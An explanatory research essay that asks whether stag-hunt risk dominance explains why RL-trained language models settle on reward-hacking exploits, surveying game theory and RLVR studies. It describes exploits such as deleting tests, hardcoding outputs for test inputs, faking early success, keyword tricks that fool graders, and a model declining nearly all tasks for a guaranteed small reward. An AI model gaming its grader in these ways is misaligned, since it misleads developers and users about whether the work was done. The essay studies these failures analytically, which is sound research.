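# Reward hacking as a stag hunt: does risk dominance explain why a trained policy settles on an exploit?

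## What are a stag hunt, risk dominance and reward hacking?

In game theory, a stag hunt is a game with two stable outcomes, one that pays every player more and one that is safer. Reward hacking is a failure in machine learning in which a system trained to score highly gets the score without doing the task its designers intended. For instance, a language model asked to repair a program may delete the tests that show the program is broken. Economists and philosophers have studied the stag hunt for decades, mostly to understand why people fail to cooperate when cooperation would make them all better off. According to a well-known part of their theory, players often settle on the safer outcome. Exploiting a flawed score can also be easier and more reliable than doing the task honestly, which raises the question of whether the same theory explains why training sometimes ends at the exploit.

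### Two hunters

The story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which imagines early humans with hardly any language and no lasting society. They band together only when they have an immediate common interest. When they hunt a deer, each man understands that he has to keep his position. But if a hare runs within reach of one of them, he chases it "without scruple" and worries very little about what his companions lose. Rousseau attributed this to short-sightedness, since these people gave no thought even to the next day. In the modern game, the hunters can think ahead, and the problem is that neither knows what the other will do.

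Rousseau's story gives no numbers. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) pointed out that it leaves open questions such as what a hare is worth and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put. He settled these by assumption. In his version, two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets a share worth 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

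The general version replaces the numbers with letters. Each entry is the payoff to the hunter who chooses the row, and the other hunter faces the same table.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | a | c |
| **Hunt hare** | b | d |

The game is a stag hunt when a > b ≥ d > c. The first inequality makes stag the better choice against a stag hunter, and the last makes hare the better choice against a hare hunter. The middle one allows a hare hunter to do somewhat better when the other player hunts stag, because there is then no competition for hares. Skyrms also counts this variant as a stag hunt.

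A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. The stag hunt has two in which nobody randomises, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Cooperation is therefore stable once it exists, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the other player gives a higher payoff whatever the other does and mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium. The stag equilibrium is also payoff-dominant, meaning it gives every player more than the hare equilibrium does (a rather than d), so payoff dominance can't explain why players would settle on hare.

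### How sure a hunter has to be

Suppose a hunter thinks that the other will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then pays pa + (1 − p)c on average, and hunting hare pays pb + (1 − p)d. The first minus the second is

p(a − b) − (1 − p)(d − c),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than

p* = (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

A hunter forgoes a − b by chasing hares when the other hunts stag, and loses d − c by hunting stag when the other chases hares. The larger d − c is relative to a − b, the surer a hunter must be that the other will hunt stag before stag is worth the risk. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018) derives the same threshold, p*, with the payoffs labelled differently. The game also has a third equilibrium, in which both hunters randomise and choose stag with probability p*.

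Take a = 4, b = 3, d = 1 and c = −2, where the negative number stands for a day of wasted effort. Then a − b = 1 and d − c = 3, so p* = 3/4. A hunter who is 70 per cent sure of the other should still chase hares: stag pays 2.2 on average and hare pays 2.4. At 80 per cent the order flips, to 2.8 against 2.6. (Skyrms's own numbers, with b and d both 3, happen to give the same threshold.)

Suppose the hunter doesn't know what the other will do and treats the other's two choices as equally likely. Stag then has an average payoff of 1 and hare has an average payoff of 2, so hare is the better reply. This makes the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, because in a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy does better against an opponent who is equally likely to make either choice. Hare is risk-dominant whenever p* is above one half, which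 is equivalent to b + d > a + c.

Risk dominance comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), which defined it through deviation losses. A deviation loss is what a player gives up by leaving an equilibrium while the other player stays. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger. In the example, each hunter loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 and 9, and the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game, both players have the same loss at each equilibrium, so each product is a square and hare is risk-dominant when d − c exceeds a − b, which is equivalent to p* > 1/2.

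van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, offer a bet that makes the pull of the safe choice easy to feel. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium, and the better one. But the formula puts the threshold at 0.9, and the two economists suspect that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

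Some features of risk dominance are easy to miss.

- A stag hunt does not have to favour hare. With a = 4, b = d = 1 and c = 0 the threshold falls to 1/4, and stag is then both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. An argument that the safe option wins needs the actual sizes of the payoffs, and the mere shape of the table will not do.
- The size of the prize can be irrelevant. Add 100 to both entries in the left-hand column of the example, so that a = 104 and b = 103. Mutual stag hunting is now enormously better than mutual hare hunting, yet a − b is still 1 and p* is still 3/4.
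- The neat agreement between definitions holds only for two players. van Damme and Carlsson studied larger groups in which the safe choice pays a fixed fraction of the prize. If the stag hunt succeeds only when everybody joins, Harsanyi and Selten's full definition favours the safe choice at smaller and smaller fractions as the group grows. The rule based on products of losses keeps the cut-off at one half, whatever the number of hunters.

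Risk dominance identifies the safer equilibrium, but showing that this equilibrium is also more likely to happen requires an account of how the players arrive at their choices. In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance where the two conflict, because they thought rational players could trust one another to pick the better equilibrium. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995.

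### Basins of attraction

The simplest such account does away with reasoning altogether. Imagine a very large population in which each member always hunts stag or always hunts hare. Members meet in random pairs, play the game and leave offspring (or attract imitators) in proportion to their payoffs. Let x be the share of stag hunters. Miękisz lets a small fraction of the population play in each short interval, works out the new share and shrinks the interval to zero. The result is the replicator equation, under which a type's share grows in proportion to the share itself times the type's advantage over the population average. With two types it becomes

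dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff of stag − payoff of hare).

A stag hunter in this population meets another stag hunter with probability x, so the payoff difference is the one from the previous calculation with x in place of p. For the running example,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

(Miękisz's derivation treats payoffs as numbers of offspring and so needs them to be non-negative. Adding 2 to every entry of the table fixes that and leaves the equation as it was.)

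The sign of the last factor determines whether the share of stag hunters grows or shrinks. Below x = 3/4 it shrinks until none remain, and above 3/4 it grows until everyone hunts stag. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the process ends at that outcome. Here the basin for hare runs from 0 to 3/4, and the basin for stag runs from 3/4 to 1.

In general, the border between the basins lies at p*, which is also how sure a single hunter must be that the other will hunt stag before hunting stag is the better choice. Hare's basin has length p*, so it is the larger one exactly when p* > 1/2. In symmetric two-by-two games, this is the same condition that makes hare risk-dominant.

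Under these dynamics, where a population ends up depends on where it starts. If every initial share of stag hunters were equally likely, three populations in four would end up hunting hare. But a population that starts with 90 per cent stag hunters ends up hunting stag, despite hare's larger basin. Skyrms observes that a population near the all-hare state cannot leave it under these dynamics, because hare hunters do best there. Models that add rare random switches of strategy select the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, wherever the population began.

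### Policies, graders and GRPO

The replicator equation applies to anything whose share grows with its payoff, so the hunters don't need to be able to think. At first sight, training a language model looks like such a process.

A model in training is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the nth prime number and lists three tests, in which the inputs 1, 5 and 10 should give 2, 11 and 29. One possible output is a program that searches for primes. Another is a program that returns 2, 11 and 29 for the test inputs and 0 for everything else. The policy gives both programs some probability, but early in training it probably gives more to programs that fail the tests.

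The grader is whatever assigns reward. Here it is a script that runs the three tests and returns 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. In other settings it may be a model trained to predict human ratings, or one that acts as a judge. The number the grader returns is the proxy reward, which is distinct from the value of what the designer intended, here a function that works for every n. The program that searches for primes is the honest strategy and the three-entry lookup table is an exploit, and both earn a proxy reward of 1.

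Real coding environments are larger but have the same weakness. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) says developers usually take a public code repository as it stood before a known bug fix, give the model the bug report, and reward it if hidden tests that failed before the fix now pass. Passing these tests only approximates a correct repair. Known exploits include changing or deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs (like the lookup table), and making the program exit early and report success.

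Policy gradient methods are a standard way to train on such a reward. The policy produces some outputs, the grader scores them, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. An output's advantage is how far its score is above or below that average.

The methods differ in how they estimate the average. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual choice for language models, trains a second network to estimate it, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes less computation. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's experiments), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty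 for moving away from a reference model keep the policy from changing too abruptly. DeepSeek later used the approach at larger scale for its reasoning model R1, according to *OR Else* (2026).

Suppose GRPO samples eight programs for the prime-number prompt: one honest solution, three lookup tables and four failures. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The honest program and each lookup table get an advantage of +1, and each failure gets −1. Training therefore reinforces both the honest solution and the exploit, but the exploit appears three times as often in the sample.

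If only one program in eight passes, its advantage is about 2.6. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages on prompts where nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail. So training strongly reinforces a trick that the policy finds once by chance on a prompt it otherwise cannot solve. If all eight programs pass, every advantage is zero, so a policy that produces only lookup tables gets no reward signal from this prompt to do anything else.

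### Reward hacking, defined

In ordinary use, reward hacking means earning a high reward without completing the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The value of a policy, J, is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if switching from some policy to another raises J under the proxy reward but lowers J under the true reward.

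Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but their true values are 1 and 2. This reversal makes the proxy hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal is possible.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the definition to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training with automatic checks. In their model, the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The proxy value is the probability that the checker accepts the policy's answer, and the true value is the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose that on the prime-number prompt a policy writes an honest solution 30 per cent of the time and a lookup table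 10 per cent of the time, and that further training changes these figures to 10 and 80 per cent. The proxy value rises from 0.4 to 0.9, while the true value falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

Observing such a gap requires a second, better grader that plays no part in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this design. Its experiments train four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, by GRPO on 1,461 programming-contest problems. The reward comes from a leaky evaluator, plus a small formatting component, and a strict evaluator is used only for auditing.

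Later papers define reward hacking differently. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues compare the optimised policy with a fixed base policy and call the result reward hacking only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward. In one of their examples, the proxy is average traffic speed, and the best-scoring policy has autonomous cars block the on-ramps so that the highway flows freely. Typical human driving earns a higher true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict definition. If honest solutions rise from 10 to 50 per cent during training and then fall to 30 per cent as an exploit takes over, the run shows a reversal in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but it still ends above its starting point. The definition from Skalse and colleagues suits a question about where training goes, because it identifies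 the fall from 50 to 30 per cent.

This definition does not predict when training will end at an exploit, because Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path that training takes. They also prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant, meaning that it ranks all policies as equal. Almost any useful proxy is therefore hackable somewhere. Yet plenty of training runs with imperfect graders produce models that do the intended task, so hackability alone does not distinguish those runs from the ones that end at an exploit.

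### The conjecture

Risk dominance might explain why a policy settles on an exploit, if the honest strategy is the stag and the exploit is the hare. Under this conjecture, honest work earns the most when everything it depends on goes right and little otherwise, while the exploit earns a decent reward either way. The exploit would then be risk-dominant and have the larger basin of attraction, so the policy would settle on it even though the honest strategy would earn more if training could reach it.

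A short search found no published work that explicitly makes this mapping, so the derivations that apply the game to training are original except where a source is cited. The payoffs in the table have to be proxy rewards because the true value never enters the update. The conjecture therefore covers only cases in which the honest strategy, at its best, earns a higher proxy reward than the exploit, yet training still ends at the exploit. If the exploit always scores higher, ordinary optimisation already explains the result.

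## Why does the safer equilibrium win in the theory?

Under the replicator equation, a population in which everybody hunts stag keeps hunting stag, however large hare's basin of attraction is. Hare can win from every starting point only if something occasionally moves the population out of the stag equilibrium. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, used rare mistakes for this. Both found that when mistakes are very rare, a population playing a stag hunt spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if the other equilibrium would give everybody a higher payoff.

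### Counting mutations

Suppose 20 players play the running example, with a = 4, b = 3, d = 1 and c = −2. Each player is equally likely to meet any of the other 19, so the average payoff from either choice depends only on how many of those 19 hunt stag. In every period, some players can revise their choice. They pick whichever of stag and hare would earn more on average against the others' current choices, without forecasting what the others will do next. Each player also has a small probability ε of doing the opposite of what this rule prescribes, which is called a mutation. A mutation can represent a slip, a deliberate experiment or the arrival of a newcomer who doesn't know how the others play. This version of the model comes from Weidenholzer's (2010) survey, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, which changes some details of the original but not its result.

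Without mutations, the population ends up all-hare or all-stag and stays there. Stag is the better reply when more than three quarters of the other players hunt it, which means at least 15 of the 19.

If everybody is hunting hare and 14 players mutate to stag, the six remaining hare hunters each see 14 stag hunters, which is one too few, and the mutants each see only 13. Everyone who revises picks hare, and the population returns to all hare. With 15 mutants, the five remaining hare hunters each see 15 stag hunters and would switch to stag, but the mutants each see 14 and would switch back. The outcome then depends on who revises first, so 15 is the smallest number of mutations that can move the population from hare to stag.

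If everybody starts out hunting stag, five mutations produce the same state of 15 stag hunters and five hare hunters, from which the population can shift to everybody hunting hare. The shift from hare to stag takes 15 mutations.

Because mutations are independent, each additional one multiplies the probability by roughly ε. With ε = 0.01, the chance that exactly five of 20 stag hunters mutate in the same period is about 1.3 in a million. The chance that exactly 15 of 20 hare hunters do so is about 1.5 in 10²⁶. Leaving hare is so much rarer than leaving stag that the population spends nearly all its time at hare. As ε shrinks, the ratio of the second chance to the first shrinks like ε¹⁰.

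For N players, leaving hare takes (N − 1)p* mutations and leaving stag takes (N − 1)(1 − p*), both rounded up. In a large enough population, hare is therefore harder to leave exactly when p* is above one half, which is also the condition for hare to be risk-dominant. Here too, the size of the prize does not appear in the condition.

### Stochastic stability

Mutations make it possible to get from any state to any other. Over a long enough time, the share of periods that the population spends in each state therefore settles at a value that depends on ε but not on the starting state. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not vanish as ε shrinks towards zero. In the running example, only all-hare is stochastically stable.

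Young reached a similar result with players who know less. In the model as Weidenholzer describes it, each role, such as buyer or seller, has its own population. In each round, one player from each population looks at a random sample of recent rounds and picks the best reply to it. Players occasionally make mistakes. In two-by-two coordination games, this process also settles at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, so the result does not depend on everybody seeing the whole population.

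*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) gives a general way to count the mutations. The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mutations that gets the population out of its basin, and the coradius is the number needed to reach it from the worst other starting state. *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Norman, 2003) explains that the radius measures how persistent a convention is and the coradius measures how readily it emerges. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its radius exceeds its coradius. All-hare has a radius of 15 and a coradius of 5, so it is stochastically stable.

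### How long is the long run?

The expected wait before a population of stag hunters switches to hunting hare is of order ε⁻⁵ periods. For ε = 0.01 that is ten billion, but there are 15,504 ways to choose which five players mutate, so the true figure is closer to hundreds of thousands.

With 200 players the theory makes the same prediction, but leaving stag takes 50 mutations. The chance of exactly 50 in one period is about 1 in 10⁵³, so a population that starts at stag will stay there for any practical length of time. Soon after the original result, Ellison (1993) objected in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines play in a large population with uniform matching. The wait is far shorter if players meet only a few neighbours. Weidenholzer repeats Mailath and colleagues' example of the QWERTY keyboard. Many people consider the layout inefficient, but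 it has so many users that individual experiments are very unlikely to dislodge it within a reasonable time.

Ellison's 2000 paper adds that large changes can happen quickly if there are stable stopping points along the way, because the mutations then don't have to happen together. In Ellison's illustration, as reported in the survey, a mouse needs two mutations to become a bat, and the first gives it a flap of skin. If mice with flaps survive, bats appear much sooner than if both mutations had to happen at once. The two-strategy stag hunt with uniform matching has no such stopping point, because every mixed population moves toward all stag or all hare, so the wait for hare remains of order ε⁻⁵.

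### What the result takes for granted

Applying this theory to training requires finding a counterpart for each of its assumptions, or showing that the conclusion holds without that assumption.

- There is a population of separate players, each of whom currently hunts either stag or hare.
- Matching is uniform, so every player is equally likely to meet every other.
- Players who revise choose the better reply to the average of what the others are doing.
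- Mutations are independent and equally likely in every state. If they are more frequent at one equilibrium than at the other, the prediction can reverse.
- The game has only two strategies.
- The process runs for a very long time, and ε is close to zero.

This result depends on the assumption about better replies. Suppose instead that the 20 players meet in random pairs and then copy whoever earned the most. At all-hare, everybody earns 1. If two players mutate to stag and meet each other, each earns 4, and everyone who revises copies them. Returning to all-hare takes at least ten mutations, because a hare hunter can earn at most 3 and nobody copies one as long as two stag hunters meet somewhere. Stag is therefore the stochastically stable outcome. The payoffs are unchanged, but players who copy the top earner ignore the stag hunters who earned −2. Weidenholzer credits Robson and Vega-Redondo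 with the general result that imitation under random pairing leads to the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

The prediction also depends on restricting the game to two strategies, even if nobody would sensibly choose a third. The survey describes a construction by Kim and Wong that adds a third strategy, sabotage. With the running example's numbers, a saboteur always loses 300, and the other player loses 200 if hunting hare or 100 if hunting stag. Sabotage is worse than stag or hare whatever anyone else does. But with one saboteur among 19 hare hunters, a hare hunter earns −9.6 on average and would earn −7.2 by switching to stag. If the others revise before the saboteur does, they all switch. A single mutation is now enough to leave hare, while leaving stag still takes five, so the long-run prediction changes from hare to stag.

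### Two gradient learners

None of these players learns by gradient ascent, but reinforcement learning researchers have studied stag hunts between pairs of learners that do. The mathematics for the simplest case is short.

Let the first learner hunt stag with probability θ₁ and the second with probability θ₂. Each learner repeatedly adjusts its own probability in the direction that raises its expected payoff. The slope of the first learner's expected payoff with respect to θ₁ is the payoff difference between stag and hare from the single hunter's calculation, with θ₂ in place of p. So θ₁ rises when θ₂ is above p* and falls when θ₂ is below it. Likewise, θ₂ rises when θ₁ is above p* and falls when θ₁ is below it.

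Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a limit on how often such a pair ends up hunting stag. They start each learner at a random probability, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Write r for (a − b)/(d − c), and suppose r is below 1, which makes hare risk-dominant. The chance of reaching the stag equilibrium is then at most

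(2r + r²) / (1 + 2r + r²).

Since p* = 1/(1 + r), this equals 1 − p*². Both learners start below p* with probability p*². Both slopes are then negative, so both learners drift down to hare. Under the theorem, every other start counts as a possible success.

That formula is generous. With exact slopes and very small steps, the two learners' probabilities of hunting stag converge while their average moves away from p*. They reach stag exactly when their starting average is above p*, which has probability 2(1 − p*)² when hare is risk-dominant. The table compares the two formulas for a = 4, b = 3 and d = 1 as the payoff from hunting stag alone gets worse.

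| Payoff from hunting stag alone (c) | Threshold p* | Upper limit on reaching stag | Chance with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 44% | 12.5% |
| −5 | 0.86 | 27% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 0.95 | 9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.98 | 4% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues also trained agents with PPO on the games in the last four rows, using ten random seeds. The agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as c fell. Ten seeds are too few to estimate a rate of a few per cent, but the decline is consistent with the theorem.

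In the exact-gradient model, most pairs end at hare because most random starts lie in hare's basin. Unlike the 20-player model, this one has no mutations, so a pair that starts in stag's basin goes to stag and stays there. The percentages in the table therefore depend on starting points being uniformly random, an assumption that suits an agent trained from scratch. A language model already has strong tendencies from pretraining when reinforcement learning begins, so its odds of reaching stag could be much better or much worse.

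### Changing the rewards

If learners avoid stag because of the loss from hunting it alone, reducing that loss should lead them to choose stag more often. Researchers tried two ways of reducing it.

The earlier comes from Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. They let a learner maximise (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. A selfish learner has α = 0, and one with α = 0.5 cares about both rewards equally. They show that the threshold becomes

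p* = ((d − c) − α(b − c)) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

In the running example with α = 0, stag is the learner's better choice only if its partner plays stag with probability above 0.75. This threshold falls to 0.5 at α = 0.2, where hare stops being risk-dominant, and to 0.125 at α = 0.5. Above α = 0.6, the learner does better with stag whatever its partner does. In the exact-gradient model with random starts, two selfish learners reach stag 12.5 per cent of the time. This rises to about 62 per cent if one of them has α = 0.5 and about 97 per cent if both do.

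In their simplest experiment, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of policy-gradient learners from random starting points. Hunting stag together paid 2, the safe option always paid 1, and they varied the payoff for hunting stag alone. Selfish pairs did badly when that payoff was low. Making one learner prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither change guaranteed success. The difference between the two changes was smaller than the exact-gradient model gives for the running example.

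Larger groups were harder to help coordinate. With five learners in a star-shaped network, a prosocial learner at the centre greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt stag, but a single prosocial learner had little influence when every learner played with every other. In another game, five players each chose an effort level, and the lowest effort determined what everyone received, less a deduction for their own effort. Coordination remained poor in this game even when all five were prosocial and the reward for joint effort was high.

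Tang and colleagues instead changed the game's payoffs. Their method, reward randomisation, draws new payoffs at random, trains a pair of learners on the resulting game, and repeats this many times. It then scores every pair on the original game and keeps the best. The learners never have to find stag while the original loss applies.

The case where all four payoffs are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 shows why this works. In a quarter of the random games, stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so the learners always find it. In another quarter, both-stag and both-hare are equilibria, and by symmetry the learners are equally likely to end at either. The chance of reaching both-stag is therefore 3/8 per game, and the chance of reaching it in at least one of ten games is about 99 per cent, however low c was in the original game. The published theorem gives a slightly higher chance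 per game, at least 0.4. With ordinary gradient ascent on the original game, the number of restarts needed grows at least in proportion to (d − c)/(a − b).

They then tested the idea in games where hunting takes many steps. In Monster-Hunt, two agents move around a five-by-five grid with two apples and a monster that chases whichever agent is closer. An agent gains 2 for eating an apple, gains 5 if both agents catch the monster together, and loses 2 if it meets the monster alone. Across three seeds, reward randomisation consistently found strategies with much higher payoffs than those found by ordinary policy gradient, shared rewards or several exploration methods. One useful set of random rewards kept the prize for a joint catch but removed the apples' value and the penalty for meeting the monster alone.

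The last stage of that experiment bears most directly on the conjecture about exploits. After choosing the best pair, Tang and colleagues restored the original rewards and continued training. The pair kept hunting the monster instead of going back to the apples, and it got better at hunting. The two agents met first and then moved towards the monster together, whereas some earlier pairs had stood in one place and waited. The same rewards and kind of training therefore led to different outcomes depending on where training began, as one would expect if each equilibrium has its own basin.

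The opposite drift occurred in Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by eating smaller cells. Two agents trained on the ordinary rewards at first learned to hunt and sometimes cooperated. Then one would happen to eat the other and collect a large immediate bonus. The policies became aggressive, and eventually the agents kept apart and hunted alone. In a version with no penalty for losing mass, agents trained with reward randomisation and then trained further earned an average of 8.9, compared with 3.3 for a population of policies trained in parallel and 3.2 for agents trained with a method that rewards exploration.

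Agents in these experiments sometimes fail to hunt stag for reasons other than risk. In a grid game by Peysakhovich and Lerer where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it because they seldom stepped on it at the same moment while exploring at random. In another of their games, agents could pick young plants for themselves or wait until the plants matured and both agents would benefit. Changing how long the plants stayed young did not affect either equilibrium's payoff, but it changed what random behaviour earned early in training, and so which equilibrium the agents found. A learner may settle for the safe option because the better one is risky or because it has hardly ever seen the better one succeed, and the final policy looks the same in both cases.

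## Who is the second player when one policy is trained?

Tang and colleagues trained agents in pairs, so each agent's reward depended partly on its partner's choice. Language model training usually involves only one policy, and the obvious candidate for the second player is the grader. The policy either works honestly or exploits, and the grader either checks the intended task or checks something else. The table below shows the policy's proxy reward in each case, with numbers invented to make the game a stag hunt.

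| | The grader checks the intended task | The grader checks something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest work** | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Exploit** | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Honest work earns only 0.1 in the right-hand column because a grader that checks for the wrong thing can reject good work. A script that compares strings, for example, may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". The exploit might be a formulaic answer that gets partial credit from either grader.

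Suppose the grader is faithful (it checks the intended task) a fraction q of the time. Honest work then earns 0.1 + 0.9q on average, and the exploit earns 0.7. Honest work is better when q is above 2/3, which is also the threshold p* for these payoffs. If the grader is equally likely to be faithful or not, the exploit earns more, 0.7 to 0.55, and in this way it resembles a risk-dominant choice.

The resemblance depends on the 0.7 in the left-hand column. A grader that tested a prime-number program on every n would give the lookup table 0. If an exploit earns 0 from a faithful grader and 1 from the other, it averages 0.5 at even odds, which is less than honest work averages. When rewards are capped at 1, the exploit has the higher average at even odds only if the faithful grader gives it more than 0.1, so it has to fool both graders to some extent.

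Real graders fall on both sides of the threshold. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic graders and their errors. Rule-based checkers accept 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35 to 58 per cent on general science questions. If an exploit is worth 0.7, an honest and competent policy would therefore earn more than the exploit in mathematics but less in science.

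### A gamble or a game

Unlike the second hunter, a test script has no payoffs and makes no choice. It runs the same checks whatever the policy does. With a fixed grader, q is a property of the policy's environment, like the chance of rain for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The policy therefore faces a gamble, and the table describes only one player's payoffs.

If the policy works honestly with probability x, its average proxy reward is

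0.7 + x(0.9q − 0.6).

This is a straight line in x, so the best policy is all honest when q is above 2/3 and all exploit when q is below it. (At exactly 2/3, every mixture earns the same.) The replicator equation for the two strategies is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.9q − 0.6).

The hunters had two basins of attraction because the last factor changed sign with x, but here that factor doesn't contain x. At q = 0.8, the honest share rises from any starting point above zero, and at q = 0.5 it falls from any starting point below one. Each case has only one stable equilibrium, so risk dominance can't explain why the policy settles there.

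Even odds also lose their special role. They represented a hunter's ignorance of what the other would do, but a policy-gradient update requires no such guess because it averages rewards from the actual grader at its actual q. A policy may hold beliefs about its grader, but the update does not use them to calculate this average.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar equation for training with a grader that makes errors at fixed rates. Its model groups a policy's outputs into recurring types, some correct and some incorrect. J is the rate at which the grader accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. The incorrect types die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If we read the rewards in the table as chances of passing, J is 0.9q − 0.6, the same factor as above.

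Evidence from test suites with naturally occurring flaws fits this prediction. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied suites that accept some wrong programs but still separate right programs from wrong ones on average, so J is positive. During training, the share of programs that were wrong but accepted drifted down in one of the three families of runs and stayed flat in the other two, although the model predicts that such programs eventually disappear.

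However, an average over all wrong outputs can hide a single trick that always works. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic with a grader that also accepted any output containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a clean grader. Accuracy can collapse this way even if the grader accepts very few wrong answers at the start.

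Gupta and Joshi also report that training did not exploit a false positive that fired only half the time, because its advantage over other outputs was too small. This result fits the view of an exploit as a gamble, where a trick spreads if it earns more on average than the policy's other outputs and a success rate of one half has no special significance.

### What the honest strategy would have earned

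On average, an exploit may earn more proxy reward than honest work at its best, the same amount, or less.

If the exploit earns more than the intended behaviour, the reward is misspecified and ordinary optimisation explains the result. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives an example with three states. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward, then returns to the common state for a long time. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and a round trip takes 100 steps, so repeating the trip earns 0.99 per step. Now suppose the proxy assigns the intermediate state a reward of 5 because good things usually follow it. Under the proxy, staying there earns 5 per step, while the round trip earns only 1.05. The best policy under the proxy therefore earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

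The two strategies can also earn the same reward, as the honest prime-number program and the lookup table do when both pass every test. Moya and colleagues point out that the training objective then depends only on the total probability of accepted outputs, which can be split in any way between correct answers and hacks. Even a complete record of the training run looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong.

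Training can still change the split between hacks and correct answers. Moya and colleagues show that the hacked share of accepted outputs grows when the sum of two terms is positive. One term is never negative and increases with the hacked share, other things equal, so hacks can promote their own growth. The other measures whether the change in parameters that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. It can be negative enough to stop the growth. Neither term depends on one strategy being safer than the other, since hacks and correct answers earn the same reward for certain.

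Egashira and colleagues created a tie between exact and approximate answers by giving full reward to any answer close enough to the correct one. Within about 50 steps, almost every output earned the full reward. That left little signal to improve the arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off below the accuracy reached with a clean grader.

The conjecture covers only the remaining case, in which honest work would earn more than the exploit. Under pass/fail grading, many familiar hacks fall outside this case, because an exploit that always passes already earns the maximum of 1 and honest work can at best tie with it. For honest work to earn more, the exploit must sometimes fail or the grader must award partial credit.

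A run in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a good candidate. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0 for an incorrect one and 0.1 for declining. The model ended up declining 97.5 per cent of the validation tasks and solving 1.5 per cent, for an average reward of about 0.11.

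Attempting the tasks should have brought a much higher reward. In a separate test, Agarwal and colleagues forced another solver to answer everything. They had trained it from the same base model but in a different way. It failed 58 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.42. Even on the tasks it would have declined, it failed 86 per cent of the time, and the average reward of 0.14 is still more than 0.1. The comparison isn't exact because the two solvers were trained differently, but the gap is large.

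Declining resembles hunting hare because it gives a small, guaranteed reward, but risk dominance favours attempting by a wide margin. Attempting gives 1 or 0 and declining gives 0.1, so p* is only 0.1, and at even odds attempting earns 0.5 on average. Something other than risk dominance must therefore have led the model to decline.

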